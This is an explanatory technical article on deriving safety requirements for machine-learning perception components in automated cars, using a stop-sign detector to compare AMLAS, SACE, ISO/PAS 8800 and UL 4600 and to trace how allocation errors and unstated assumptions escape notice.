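# Deriving safety requirements for machine-learning components from system-level hazards

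## Hazards, requirements and assumptions

Safety engineering keeps the risk of harm from a technical system within acceptable limits. Engineers usually start with the whole system, such as a vehicle, an aircraft or a clinical service. They list the ways it could hurt someone, decide how rare each must be, and work out what every part must do for the system to stay within those limits. For a valve or a hand-written control program, this produces a specification that an inspector can check item by item.

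Many newer systems contain machine-learning (ML) models, such as a neural network that finds road signs in camera images, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of being explicitly programmed. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists this as one of two significant differences from classical software. The other is that learning is statistical. For an ML component, the derivation must therefore end in requirements that a team can train and test a model against. Guidance on this is available in AMLAS (a method developed at the University of York), ISO/PAS 8800 (an automotive specification) and UL 4600 (a standard for autonomous products).

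The example here is a car that must stop at a stop sign. A camera sends images to a neural network, which marks the signs in them. Further software turns the marks into a list of objects with positions. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, reads the list and brakes.

### From hazard to allocated requirement

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. In this case, the hazard is the car entering the junction without having stopped. A network missing a sign is not in itself a hazard, since a network that misses signs on a test bench endangers nobody. ISO 26262, the international functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard more narrowly as "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour". In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued for broadening this definition, because a driver who overrates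 an assistance function and stops watching the road is in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned. The broader definition also suits learned components, because a network that misses a small share of signs may be performing exactly as well as its makers expected, rather than malfunctioning.

The matching system safety requirement is that the car stop before the stop line wherever a stop sign applies to it. No machine manages this every time, so the requirement needs a risk acceptance criterion, a statement of how much residual risk is tolerable. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) say this criterion can come from existing systems (for the stop sign, presumably human drivers), existing standards, or the judgement of experts and users. ISO 26262 sorts risks into Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from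 A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers assign a level to the safety goal for a hazard, and every requirement they derive from that goal inherits it. The level determines how rigorous development and testing must be, but not how many missed signs are tolerable.

Allocation assigns a system safety requirement, or a share of the system's risk budget, to one component. For perception, the requirement might be that the component shall report the sign and its position when the car is a certain distance from the stop line. Hawkins and colleagues keep this statement free of any ML technique or metric, so that it would also apply to a component built without ML. They also allow a weaker requirement when other parts of the architecture reduce the risk. If the car carries a digital map of stop signs, perception can miss a few more. A supervising driver may also justify a weaker requirement, but the allowance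 must be reduced to account for automation bias, the human tendency to go along with a machine's output. A temporary sign at roadworks is missing from the map and may also look unlike the signs in the training images, so the map and perception can both fail at the same junction.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as paved roads in one mapped town, without snow. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe developers who confine automated cars to fenced-off urban districts with detailed maps, or to certain stretches of highway in limited weather. Each restriction reduces the situations that the requirements must cover, but also makes the car less useful.

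The ML model is the trained function alone, while the ML component also includes the processing before and after it and the hardware on which it runs. A network can mark the sign correctly in every image while the component fails, because the computation took too long or a filter discarded the weaker detections. Hawkins and colleagues note that tests of the model alone cannot show whether requirements with real-time targets are met.

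An ML safety requirement restates an allocated requirement in a form that a team can train and test a model against. It may be a performance requirement, which sets a threshold on a measured quantity such as recall, the share of real signs that the model finds. It may also be a robustness requirement, which demands that performance hold over stated variations such as low sun. Coverage requirements state which conditions and combinations of conditions the data and tests must include. All of this contributes to the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment.

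### From model error to harm

Suppose that evening sun washes out the sign and the network marks nothing in one image. This is a model error, meaning a wrong output for one input. (Statisticians also use "error" for the distance between a learned function and the ideal one, and safety engineers use it for a step on the way to a failure. Delseny and colleagues point out this conflict.) A tracker, the software that links detections from image to image, can fill a gap of an image or two. If the misses continue and the component has not reported the sign by the distance at which the planner needs it, the component has failed. The map doesn't list the sign either, so the planner maintains speed and the car crosses the line, at which point the hazard exists. Harm follows if a cyclist is crossing and neither can avoid the other.

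Each link depends on something outside the model, so the same error can be harmless or fatal. Missing a stop sign far from the junction is harmless if the following images show it clearly. Missing it over the last stretch before the line can put the car into cross traffic, though late at night the road may be empty. The direction of the error matters too. Hawkins and colleagues compare a 40 mph speed sign read as 30 with the same sign read as 70, two misclassifications that count equally in an accuracy score. A false stop sign detection is a nuisance on a quiet street but dangerous on a fast road with a lorry close behind.

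How errors cluster in time also matters. Burton and colleagues describe a network that rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% likely to be a human and 67% likely to be a road sign in the next, although the two frames look the same to a person. A tracker can compensate for a brief error like this, but not for errors caused by glare that lasts for the whole approach, even if both produce the same average error rate over a test set. Salay and colleagues point out that the estimate of this average carries only a statistical guarantee, and that the rate may differ over the finite run of inputs a car receives in service.

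Engineers must therefore argue step by step from the model's measurable errors to risk at the level of the car, because they cannot measure that risk directly from the model. The analysis runs from the car to the model as well as from the model to the car, since studying the model's outputs may reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed for the car.

### The satisfaction argument

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out in the 1990s what it takes for a piece of software to secure a property of the world around it. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate the requirement, which describes what the customer wants to be true in the world, from the specification, which describes what the machine must do at its interface with the world. Between the two stand environment properties: facts that hold whatever the machine does. A common name for these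 is domain assumptions. With R for the requirement, S for the specification and E for the domain assumptions, the argument has the form

E, S ⊢ R

which reads "from E and S one can deduce R". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, insists that the deduction use no further knowledge of the environment. An assumption that is true but missing from E therefore leaves a hole. The system may be safe, but nobody has shown it. Zave has since named *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which she and Jackson published in 1997, as the place where the framework reached its mature form, and the 1995 paper as a complete example.

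That example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never exceed coins paid. The software receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to a halfway position, but none when a visitor enters. It can also lock or unlock the barrier. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never exceed pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier, so the software can limit pushes by locking it. If the software keeps the number of pushes at or below the number of coins, entries cannot exceed coins either.

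The time limit for locking depends on hydraulic damping, which puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows. At least 10 more pass before the next push, so the software has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier once the credit has run out. Jackson and Zave recommend using the delay, because another coin may arrive in the meantime and make locking unnecessary. If the damper wears and the 750 milliseconds shrink to 500, software that locks after 700 still meets its specification, but a visitor can get in without paying.

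Jackson distinguishes programming mistakes from failures that occur because engineers reasoned wrongly about the environment. In the latter, the hardware and software can both meet their specifications and still produce disastrous results. He adds that the environment assumptions, E, must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running in it. Traffic patterns and human habits change in response to new systems, so an assumption that was true when engineers surveyed the environment may be false a year later.

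For the stop sign, R is that the car come to rest before the line. What counts as environment depends on who is building: Jackson uses the word for whatever the developers take as given. For a perception team that includes the planner, the brakes and the tyres as well as the road. Let S be: report every visible stop sign that faces the car, at the latest when the car is a distance d from the line. Elementary mechanics gives

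d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed of approach, t the delay between the report and the start of braking, and a the deceleration that the road allows. Each symbol on the right-hand side stands for a domain assumption, and the formula rests on others that do not appear in it.

| Domain assumption | How it can be false | What happens although perception meets S |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is visible from distance d | A hedge has grown over it | There is no visible sign to report, and the car drives on |
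| The road allows deceleration a | Ice | The report comes in time and the car slides over the line |
| Braking starts within t of the first report | The planner waits for the same sign in several successive images | Braking starts too late |
| The car approaches at v or slower | The authority has raised the speed limit | d is too short |
| The stop line is level with the sign | The line lies several metres before the sign | The car stops at the sign, beyond the line |

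The ice violates an assumption that somebody probably wrote down. The planner's waiting rule is more likely to be missing from every document, because the perception and planning teams each take the other's component as given. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the Jackson and Zave scheme to ML systems, divides responsibility in a similar way in its example. The perception component must detect a pedestrian crossing, and the braking component must brake if a pedestrian is crossing. But the braking component has access only to what perception reports. Together, these duties ensure a safe car only if a further statement specifies how late, how briefly or with how little confidence perception may report a pedestrian and still cause the brakes to act. Engineers can record such statements as a contract, which sets out what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about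 its outputs. The component's consumer is whatever acts on those outputs, whether a tracker, a planner or a person.

Once engineers have stated an assumption, they can act on it. They can exclude ice from the ODD, lower the speed when the road is slippery, or write a requirement for the planner. They can also strengthen S. Halving a doubles the braking term in d, so the component would have to find the sign from much further away, where the sign fills fewer pixels and is harder for the network to detect. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to state explicitly every assumption they discover while writing ML safety requirements, either in the description of the environment or as an additional requirement.

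No list of such assumptions is ever complete. Jackson concedes that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and even the simple turnstile example shows this. The zoo also wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter, but Jackson and Zave remark that, strictly speaking, no software could ensure this, because a police cordon might block the way.

### Learned components and the semantic gap

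Under Jackson and Zave's 1995 rule, a specification may mention only what the machine and the world share, such as the coin signal and the push signal. Jackson explains that it is easy to be exact about such signals because engineers design devices to make them unambiguous. For example, they build keyboards so that nobody has to wonder whether a key was hit, whereas people can dispute whether one car hit another. A camera-based component shares pixel values with the world, but not stop signs, so "report every visible stop sign" is still a requirement under this rule. A specification would have to state a condition on arrays of pixels, and nobody knows how to write that condition. Developers instead use a training set, a large collection of images with labels that mark where the signs are.

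Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers specify each part fully and can check each refinement against the level above. A training set cannot serve as such a specification because it is only a finite sample. Drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, they suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules capture human categories only in part and people also need examples. Regulations fix a stop sign's shape, colour and wording, but somebody still has to decide whether to count a sign on the folding arm of a school bus, in a road worker's hand or in the back of a lorry. The people who label the images make these decisions, which become part of the specification even if nobody records them. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position means little until a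 labelling rule fixes which point of the body marks that position, and they suggest the extremity closest to the roadway.

Salay and colleagues propose partial specification. The standard can require conventional programming for any function that can be fully specified, and for the rest engineers should state the properties they can. For example, a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, so the system can discard taller detections, and developers can build the same property into training or check the model for it afterwards. For stop signs, one could add that they do not move and that they stand within a certain range of heights. Such properties remove false alarms but do not help to detect a sign or pedestrian that the model missed, and at a junction the miss is usually the dangerous error. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better data alone could bring the error rate low enough at the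 higher integrity levels, and they also call for fault tolerance, for instance several recognisers with different models and training sets, whose disagreement signals a possible failure.

AMLAS uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements they write for it. An earlier paper by Burton and colleagues, *Mind the Gaps*, defines it as the gap between intended and specified functionality, citing previous work. They attribute the gap to an operating environment too complex and changeable to describe in full, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions that used to rest on human interpretation and judgement. For example, a qualified driver needs no written rule for a stop sign half covered in snow.

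AMLAS contains a small example of the gap between a requirement's purpose and its wording. Hawkins and colleagues translate the requirement to identify pedestrians in their correct position into a limit on bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that holds the whole pedestrian. A model that draws no boxes would literally meet this limit, as would one whose boxes cover only half of each person. Companion requirements on position and on detecting a person's presence partly address the problem. A reader who knows the purpose could easily miss it, but training uses only the information in the data and the metric.

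None of this is unique to machine learning. Burton and colleagues grant that matching a specification to its intent is a general problem with complex systems, and Jackson's complaint in 1997 concerned ordinary software. Machine learning differs in what an engineer can inspect. The turnstile's specification is a page of statements that a second engineer can compare with the mechanism. With a trained network, as Burton and colleagues put it, the difficulty of deriving a specification turns into the difficulty of demonstrating that the learned behaviour meets the intent. That demonstration needs some account of the intent to test against.

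Practitioners find such accounts hard to write. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed people who develop these systems and found that they struggle to state requirements in advance and often fall back on driving scenarios and ODDs. Interviewees also reported difficulty breaking system requirements down to components and recognising when a car has left its ODD. *The missing link* (2021) discusses a derivation that starts from the rule that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and ends with a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. The paper calls the example compelling but objects that it offers no general way to derive the second requirement from the first.

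## What AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 require

AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 all require developers to justify the requirements they set for a learned component. They differ on who must justify the allocation of safety requirements to that component. A mistake in the allocation can go undetected in every later test of the model, because those tests check the model against the requirements allocated to it.

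### AMLAS Stages 1 and 2

AMLAS is guidance that no regulator enforces. Version 1 dates from February 2021. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment, and the first two contain the derivation of safety requirements for the ML component. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service. They warn against using it in isolation because it covers only the ML component. System safety requirements and acceptable risk targets have to come from elsewhere.

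Each stage uses and produces documents, which AMLAS calls artefacts and labels with letters. The right-hand column below gives the main ones for the car that must stop at a stop sign.

| Artefact | What it holds | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| [A] System safety requirements | What the whole system must do, with risk acceptance criteria | The car stops before the line, with a stated tolerable rate of failure |
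| [B] Operating environment | The conditions around the system | One mapped town, its speed limits, its signs, no snow |
| [C] System description | The architecture and the links between parts | Camera, tracker, map, planner and brakes |
| [D] ML component description | The component's role, scope and interfaces | Finds signs in images and passes them to the tracker |
| [E] Allocated safety requirements | What the component must do, free of ML terms | Report each sign and its position by distance d |
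| [H] ML safety requirements | The same demand in a form for training and testing | Thresholds on recall and position error, over a stated range of lighting |

Stage 1 has artefacts [A] to [D] as inputs and [E] as its output. In Stage 2, developers use [E] to produce [H] and record in [J] how they validated [H]. The remaining letters in these stages label argument patterns, which are templates for part of a safety case, and the arguments that developers write by filling in those templates.

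The assessment behind input [A] must determine how the component's output contributes to each hazard and express this as concrete failure conditions, such as "no sign reported by distance d" rather than "the network may be wrong". Input [B] can include facts that no sensor measures. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Its predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity, so a change in admission policy could invalidate a requirement even if the software stays the same. For [D], they describe a cancer-screening component whose performance may vary with the type and configuration of the X-ray machine, so the developers must define which machines are allowed.

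Keeping ML metrics out of artefact [E] leaves the choice of technology open and makes the requirement easier for other engineers to check. In the guidance's example, an object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, "in their correct position", when the car is 50 metres away. A brake engineer can check whether 50 metres is enough, but would struggle to check a threshold on the overlap between two bounding boxes. If the first written requirement already used such a threshold, someone would have translated a requirement about the road into one about images before anybody had to justify the translation.

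The drawback is that "correct position" is vague. It has no tolerance, so somebody must set one in Stage 2, which covers only the model rather than the whole component. One example of a performance requirement in AMLAS is that the component determine the position of a specified feature within 5 pixels. Whether that is strict depends on the camera and the distance, so judging it requires the system description and the distance in [E]. If a camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road, has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and locates a pedestrian by the point where the feet touch the ground, then at 50 metres that point lies 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 pixels below the horizon. A model that places it 5 pixels too high puts the pedestrian at 1,000 × 1.5 / 25 = 60 metres, which is 10 metres too far away. At a true distance of 10 metres, the same pixel error amounts to about 34 centimetres.

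### Why performance and robustness are both compulsory

The ML safety requirements must include performance and robustness requirements for the outputs that the system safety assessment identified as safety-related, so a generic accuracy score is not enough. Performance measures are a proxy for risk, which cannot be measured on the model itself. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying on one measure can produce a system that meets its acceptance criteria but still behaves in unintended ways. For example, a detector that reports a stop sign in every image has perfect recall despite its false detections. The requirements should reduce the sources of harm while keeping overall performance acceptable, because a car that brakes for every red object would have little practical use.

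A performance figure describes the model under the test conditions. Robustness, as AMLAS defines it, concerns inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it because the environment has changed (a flooded road) or the system has (a failing sensor). AMLAS suggests listing the ways inputs can vary, including differences within the domain (such as those between patients), external effects on the sensors, and known failure modes of the technology. One example requirement is that the component must identify a person regardless of their pose towards the camera.

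Hawkins and colleagues object to treating the training data as the requirement, as developers often do, because safety incidents are rare. They accept the appeal of not having to write everything down, but data collected in ordinary traffic may contain few or no examples of the cases that matter most. A requirement that exists only in the data would then not cover those cases, and developers still have to show that the system controls those risks.

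Other properties, such as security or interpretability, count as ML safety requirements only where they have a clear link to safety. What developers learn from the model's outputs may also change the risk rating of a system-level hazard. If the model shows behaviour that might contribute to a hazard and that nobody could have identified at system level, developers must write a requirement to prevent that behaviour.

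AMLAS requires developers to write down assumptions, some of which become "derived safety requirements". These include assumptions about the reliability and availability of sensor outputs and about the threshold of tolerable risk. Society often leaves an accountable person, such as a qualified driver or a clinician, to interpret a vague threshold case by case. Because a model takes over the decision without the accountability, domain experts and ML developers have to interpret the threshold at design time.

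### The allocation as an assumption

Each stage of AMLAS ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety cases. A goal is a claim that needs support from further goals or evidence. Context boxes specify what the terms in a claim refer to, and an assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proving.

The top goal for an ML component (G1.1) is that it satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Artefacts [B] to [E] supply the context for this goal, and two branches support it, one about development and one about deployment. The development branch leads to Stage 2, where one goal is that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones (G2.3) and another is that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements (G2.2). A separate justification must explain how the developers translated real-world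 concepts into measurable ones and name any allocated requirement that the translation did not fully capture.

Assumption A1.1 accompanies G1.1. The diagram in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) words it as the system safety process "has identified the system safety requirements allocated to the ML component", and the paper's text adds the word "correctly". So the argument proves the steps from [E] to [H] and from [H] to the model, but assumes that [E] is correct. This is slightly odd, because AMLAS makes producing [E] the first activity of Stage 1 but includes no claim that the allocation was done well.

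Suppose the engineers in the stop-sign example computed the distance d assuming that braking starts with the first report, but the planner waits until the sign is reported in five successive images. The allocated requirement is then too weak. The ML developers translate it faithfully, the model passes, and the goals below G1.1 are all true. The only false statement in the diagram is A1.1, for which the diagram requires no evidence.

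Hawkins and colleagues write that it is important to show that safety requirements have been correctly allocated to the ML component, but that this task belongs to the system safety process. The safety case for the overall system should, they write, provide the full argument and evidence. This division of labour is reasonable, since a team that trains networks cannot establish a car's braking distance. It also means that the value of a finished AMLAS safety case for the car depends on the system safety case, which other people write.

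The 2025 paper is the main restatement of AMLAS since 2021. It keeps the six stages and A1.1, and makes three changes that bear on the derivation:

- Its diagram of Stage 2 shows the environment and system descriptions, [B] and [C], as inputs. The 2021 list of inputs had only the allocated requirements and the argument pattern, although the text below it already told developers to take architecture and environment into account.
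- It asks system safety engineers and ML developers to settle this contextual information together, in order to avoid assumptions that would invalidate the safety case.
- It suggests that developers may need a separate argument for why each contextual document is good enough, though the published pattern omits these arguments for the sake of clarity.

The first change is the most useful for allocation errors, because the planner's waiting rule belongs in the system description [C]. An ML developer who has that description while choosing thresholds might notice that d is too short. But Paterson and colleagues also say that engineers can derive appropriate behaviour only where the description of the ODD is complete, and that how to assure its completeness is still a subject of research. Even their worked example, a stop-sign detector, leaves most of the vehicle safety analysis outside the paper.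 They also limit AMLAS to conventional ML components, such as image classifiers, and do not primarily address large language models.

### How much of the proof SACE supplies

York's companion guide for the whole system, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), describes eight stages that run from the operating context to verification. Version 1.1, of 27 July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage, so the treatment of requirements in Stage 4 is largely unchanged since the first issue in July 2022.

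Stage 4 works through the design in tiers. The top tier is the whole autonomous system, whose safety requirements come from a "safe operating concept", a specification of safe operation that accounts for the identified hazards. In the guide's example of an automated car, the next tier consists of sensing, control and actuation. Control then splits into perception, decision and planning, and perception splits into localisation, detection and prediction. At each tier, engineers use the requirements from the tier above [P] and the design of that tier [W] to write its requirements [Q]. These letters are SACE's and differ from those in AMLAS.

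A justification report [R] must then show that the lower requirements preserve the intent of the higher ones. The argument pattern splits this into claims:

- G4.1: the present tier adequately allocates, decomposes and interprets the requirements from the tier above.
- G4.2: the new requirements adequately capture the intent of the old ones.
- G4.3, repeated for every requirement from the tier above: one or more of the new requirements adequately capture it.

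This is close to what A1.1 lacks. For the stop sign, engineers would have to write a G4.3 claim for "the car stops before the line" and explain why "perception reports the sign by distance d", together with requirements on the planner and brakes, is enough. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, does not accept a table of links as an explanation. According to a note in it, engineers must justify why the relationship is sufficient to demonstrate intent, not just state that it exists. The check is whether the higher requirement can be satisfied if developers correctly implement the lower ones. To apply this check to the stop sign, a reviewer would have to ask when the planner brakes.

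The first remaining gap in the proof is one of scope. SACE covers requirements for subsystems but expressly excludes developing them for individual components. For those it refers readers to other guidance, which for machine learning is AMLAS. AMLAS assumes that the allocation to the component is correct. Read strictly, neither document covers the last step, from the perception subsystem to the sign detector. The Stage 4 pattern fits that step, and the guide's example of tiers extends to detection, so a careful team can apply the pattern once more, but it has to decide to do so itself.

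A second difficulty is that the Stage 4 pattern has no separate context box for domain assumptions, the E in Jackson and Zave's scheme. Its context boxes hold the old requirements, the new requirements and the design, while the operating context appears at the top of the overall argument. Engineers can include an assumption about the planner in the design, but they would have to put one about ice or hedges in the justification report, even though the deduction depends on it.

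According to the guide, some information will always remain implicit, both because the environment is complex and because engineers make some design decisions later, which call for more detail than the original requirement had. For example, if a third-party sensor cannot meet the requirement first derived for it, engineers may have to add other components and allocate the requirements again. The original justification then no longer applies, and if the team updates the car's design but not the report, the report will still justify the old design.

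SACE in turn presupposes an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" and takes risk acceptance criteria as an input, so neither York document sets the size of the risk budget.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and its neighbours

The car industry's document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, comes from the ISO subcommittee responsible for electrical and electronic components in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which requires less consensus than an International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, whether the AI performs a function or serves as a safety mechanism for something else.

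ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends two existing standards for AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a network's weights. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers functions that work as built but are still inadequate, such as a network that misses a sign against a low sun. ISO 21448 applies only to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some that don't, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

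Hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO assigns them to vehicle-level safety engineering under the two older standards or a more specific one. Like the AMLAS argument, the derivation in clause 9 therefore starts from safety requirements that someone else has allocated to the "AI system", which is roughly the ML component in the terms used here. ISO calls whatever contains the AI system the "encompassing system". ISO explains that the document has no list of thresholds because the range of applications is too wide, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on process or product. The document concentrates on principles from which each project builds its own assurance argument.

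*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body BSI, restates the requirements of this phase, using stop signs as its example. Developers first define the input space in enough detail to begin the AI safety lifecycle. Hawkins divides this space into two parts. The semantic input space is the part of the world in which the vehicle must operate safely, which he describes through the ODD. The syntactic input space concerns the incoming data, such as image size and resolution. Developers add detail to both as they learn which features affect the output.

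The division lets the component check some of the model's assumptions. In Hawkins's design, a pre-processing step may reject images that are too dark or too noisy, so that the model can rely on certain image characteristics. A rejected image could trigger a safe state at vehicle level, which gives the car a response when the assumption "images are bright enough" is false. Semantic assumptions, such as that no hedge hides a sign, are harder to check because a program cannot measure them the way it measures brightness.

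Developers then refine the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements, each of which must trace to one of two kinds of source. The first kind is an allocated safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, which could lead to a requirement to report the sign by distance d. The second kind is a factor or root cause behind the AI system's inadequacies, or a condition that triggers them. For example, if tests reveal a weakness in low sun, developers could add a requirement to keep performing in that condition.

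A justification must show that the refined requirements are reasonable. In Hawkins's restatement, it can show either that they ensure the allocated safety requirements or that they prevent or mitigate inadequacies of the AI system. The second option is weaker, because ten requirements could each address a real weakness of the network without together ensuring that the car detects the sign in time. The objectives of the phase call for a complete and consistent set of requirements that is sufficient for AI safety, so a project that justified its requirements only one weakness at a time would satisfy the justification clause but probably not meet those objectives.

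The most distinctive requirement is that developers must identify and report to the team responsible for the encompassing system when the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements, or fulfils them only for a limited part of the input space. The known inadequacies, with the regions of the input space where they occur, are a separate work product. For example, a sign detector might reach the required recall except when the sun is low behind the sign, a problem that a single average might hide. Developers must report this region to the vehicle team, which can then lower the speed there, give more weight to the map, or exclude the condition from the ODD. This reporting depends on the input space definition, which developers need to describe the region.

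AMLAS also sends findings back to the system level, but ISO/PAS 8800 treats the unmet requirement itself as something to hand over. This is realistic for learned components, which seldom perform equally well on all inputs. However, it does not reveal the planner's waiting rule. If a detector reports every sign by distance d, it meets its requirement over its whole input space, so there is no unmet requirement to hand over even if d is wrong.

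ISO lists the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised". In March 2026, two proposals for a second part appeared in ISO's records. One, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, would have been another Publicly Available Specification, but ISO marked it as abandoned on 16 March. The other, recorded on 3 March, was for a full International Standard and went ahead. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, as new projects in the committee's work programme.

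The planned Part 2 would contain the safety lifecycle and requirements that apply to any AI technology, and later parts would refine those requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. Much of clause 9's current material on supervised learning may therefore move to a part that does not yet exist. The German standards institute DIN also lists two supporting technical reports begun on 2 June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The 2024 edition remains the published text until the new series appears.

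### UL 4600 and the safety case for the whole vehicle

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, comes from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the original drafting. The first edition appeared in April 2020 and the third in March 2023. It addresses products that operate without human supervision, above all automated road vehicles. (The York guides recommend it as further reading under the name "UL4000", apparently a misprint.)

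UL 4600 is goal-based. It requires a safety case and specifies what the case must cover, but it does not prescribe a design or test method, or set a tolerable accident rate or minimum recall. A developer may use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for much of the work and cite the results as evidence. For a stop-sign detector, the developer chooses the minimum recall and must argue that it is acceptable for the vehicle in its operational design domain (ODD).

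Most of UL 4600 consists of lists of topics, which it calls prompts, such as risk assessment, perception, machine learning, interaction with people and maintenance. Some prompts are mandatory, some are required unless they do not fit the product, and others are good practice or suggestions. The lists also include pitfalls, which are arguments that have misled engineers before. Koopman sums up the approach as "did you think of that?" Engineers cannot derive a requirement from a prompt, but it can help them notice a missing assumption. For example, a team that has to explain how its perception copes with damaged or hidden signs will at least discuss the hedge in front of the stop sign, and may find that the allocated requirement covers only visible signs.

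The safety case covers the whole vehicle, so the allocation to perception and the evidence about the model belong to the same argument, and a statement like A1.1 cannot be left to someone else's safety case. If the argument about the detector depends on the planner braking at the first report, the argument about the planner should show that it does. The standard also allows for parts that a supplier has assessed separately, without knowing the final vehicle. This again divides the work between two organisations, but the supplier states what it assumed about the vehicle and the integrator has to check those assumptions.

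UL 4600 requires the safety case to support its assumptions, and indicators monitored in service are meant to show when an assumption no longer holds. The standard also requires an assessment by someone independent of the people who built the product and wrote the case, though the assessor may work for the same company. The assessor checks whether the case addresses the standard's prompts and whether its arguments and evidence are coherent. A good assessor might well ask how long the planner waits, but an assumption that appears in no prompt and occurs to neither the developer nor the assessor will stay out of the case. A long document with an answer under every heading may also be harder to examine than a short one.

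Developers can use the frameworks together on one car. UL 4600 sets the scope of the vehicle's safety case, SACE structures the decomposition, and AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 governs the learned component. The table compares the frameworks on the points where an allocation error could go unnoticed.

| Framework | Who owns the allocation | Form of the requirements | Where assumptions are recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
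| AMLAS (version 1, 2021; restated 2025) | The system safety process; Stage 1 documents the result and A1.1 takes it as correct | A metric-free requirement on the component, then performance and robustness requirements on the model | The environment description, derived safety requirements, and A1.1 for the allocation itself |
| SACE (version 1.1, 2026) | The system's engineers, tier by tier down to subsystems | Requirements at each tier that capture the intent of the tier above | The operating context, the design and the justification report |
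| ISO/PAS 8800 (first edition, 2024) | The developers of the encompassing system, under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard | AI safety requirements that trace to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a scenario or a known weakness | The input space definition and the traces; known weaknesses go to the encompassing system |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The vehicle's developer, within one safety case | Claims on listed topics, with thresholds that the developer chooses and defends | The safety case, with indicators to monitor them in service |

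## From a tolerable hazard rate to an error rate per image

AMLAS, SACE, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 all leave others to decide how much risk is tolerable. In civil aviation, engineers rate the severity of each "failure condition", aviation's term for a hazard, and regulatory guidance sets a maximum probability for each grade. Delseny and colleagues report that, at the strict end, a large transport aircraft may lose its flight controls no more than once in a billion hours, and no single failure may cause the loss.

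Makers of cars and robots have no comparable scale. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) collects principles that regulators use elsewhere. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The British principle that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" weighs each further reduction against its cost and effort. For many learned systems, Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising benchmark. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) applies this benchmark to cars. A human driver has a severe accident about every 100,000 hours, so a car 10 to 100 times better would drive 1 to 10 million hours between collisions. The benchmark depends on records of human performance. For their main case, an underwater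 vehicle that inspects offshore structures, Dong and colleagues warn that data on human divers and remote operators may be lacking, and they urge the industry to start collecting it.

### Splitting the budget

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a hazard down through its causes to basic events, such as a failed sensor. Logic gates join the levels. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, so the probabilities roughly add when they are small. If all the causes must occur together, they are joined by an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply as long as the causes are independent. Engineers can calculate upwards from the basic events to check a design, or downwards from the hazard to give each component a share of the tolerable hazard rate. Dong and colleagues expect this allocation to take several rounds, in which engineers try different shares, see which ones affect the result most,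 and retrain the model if it cannot meet its share.

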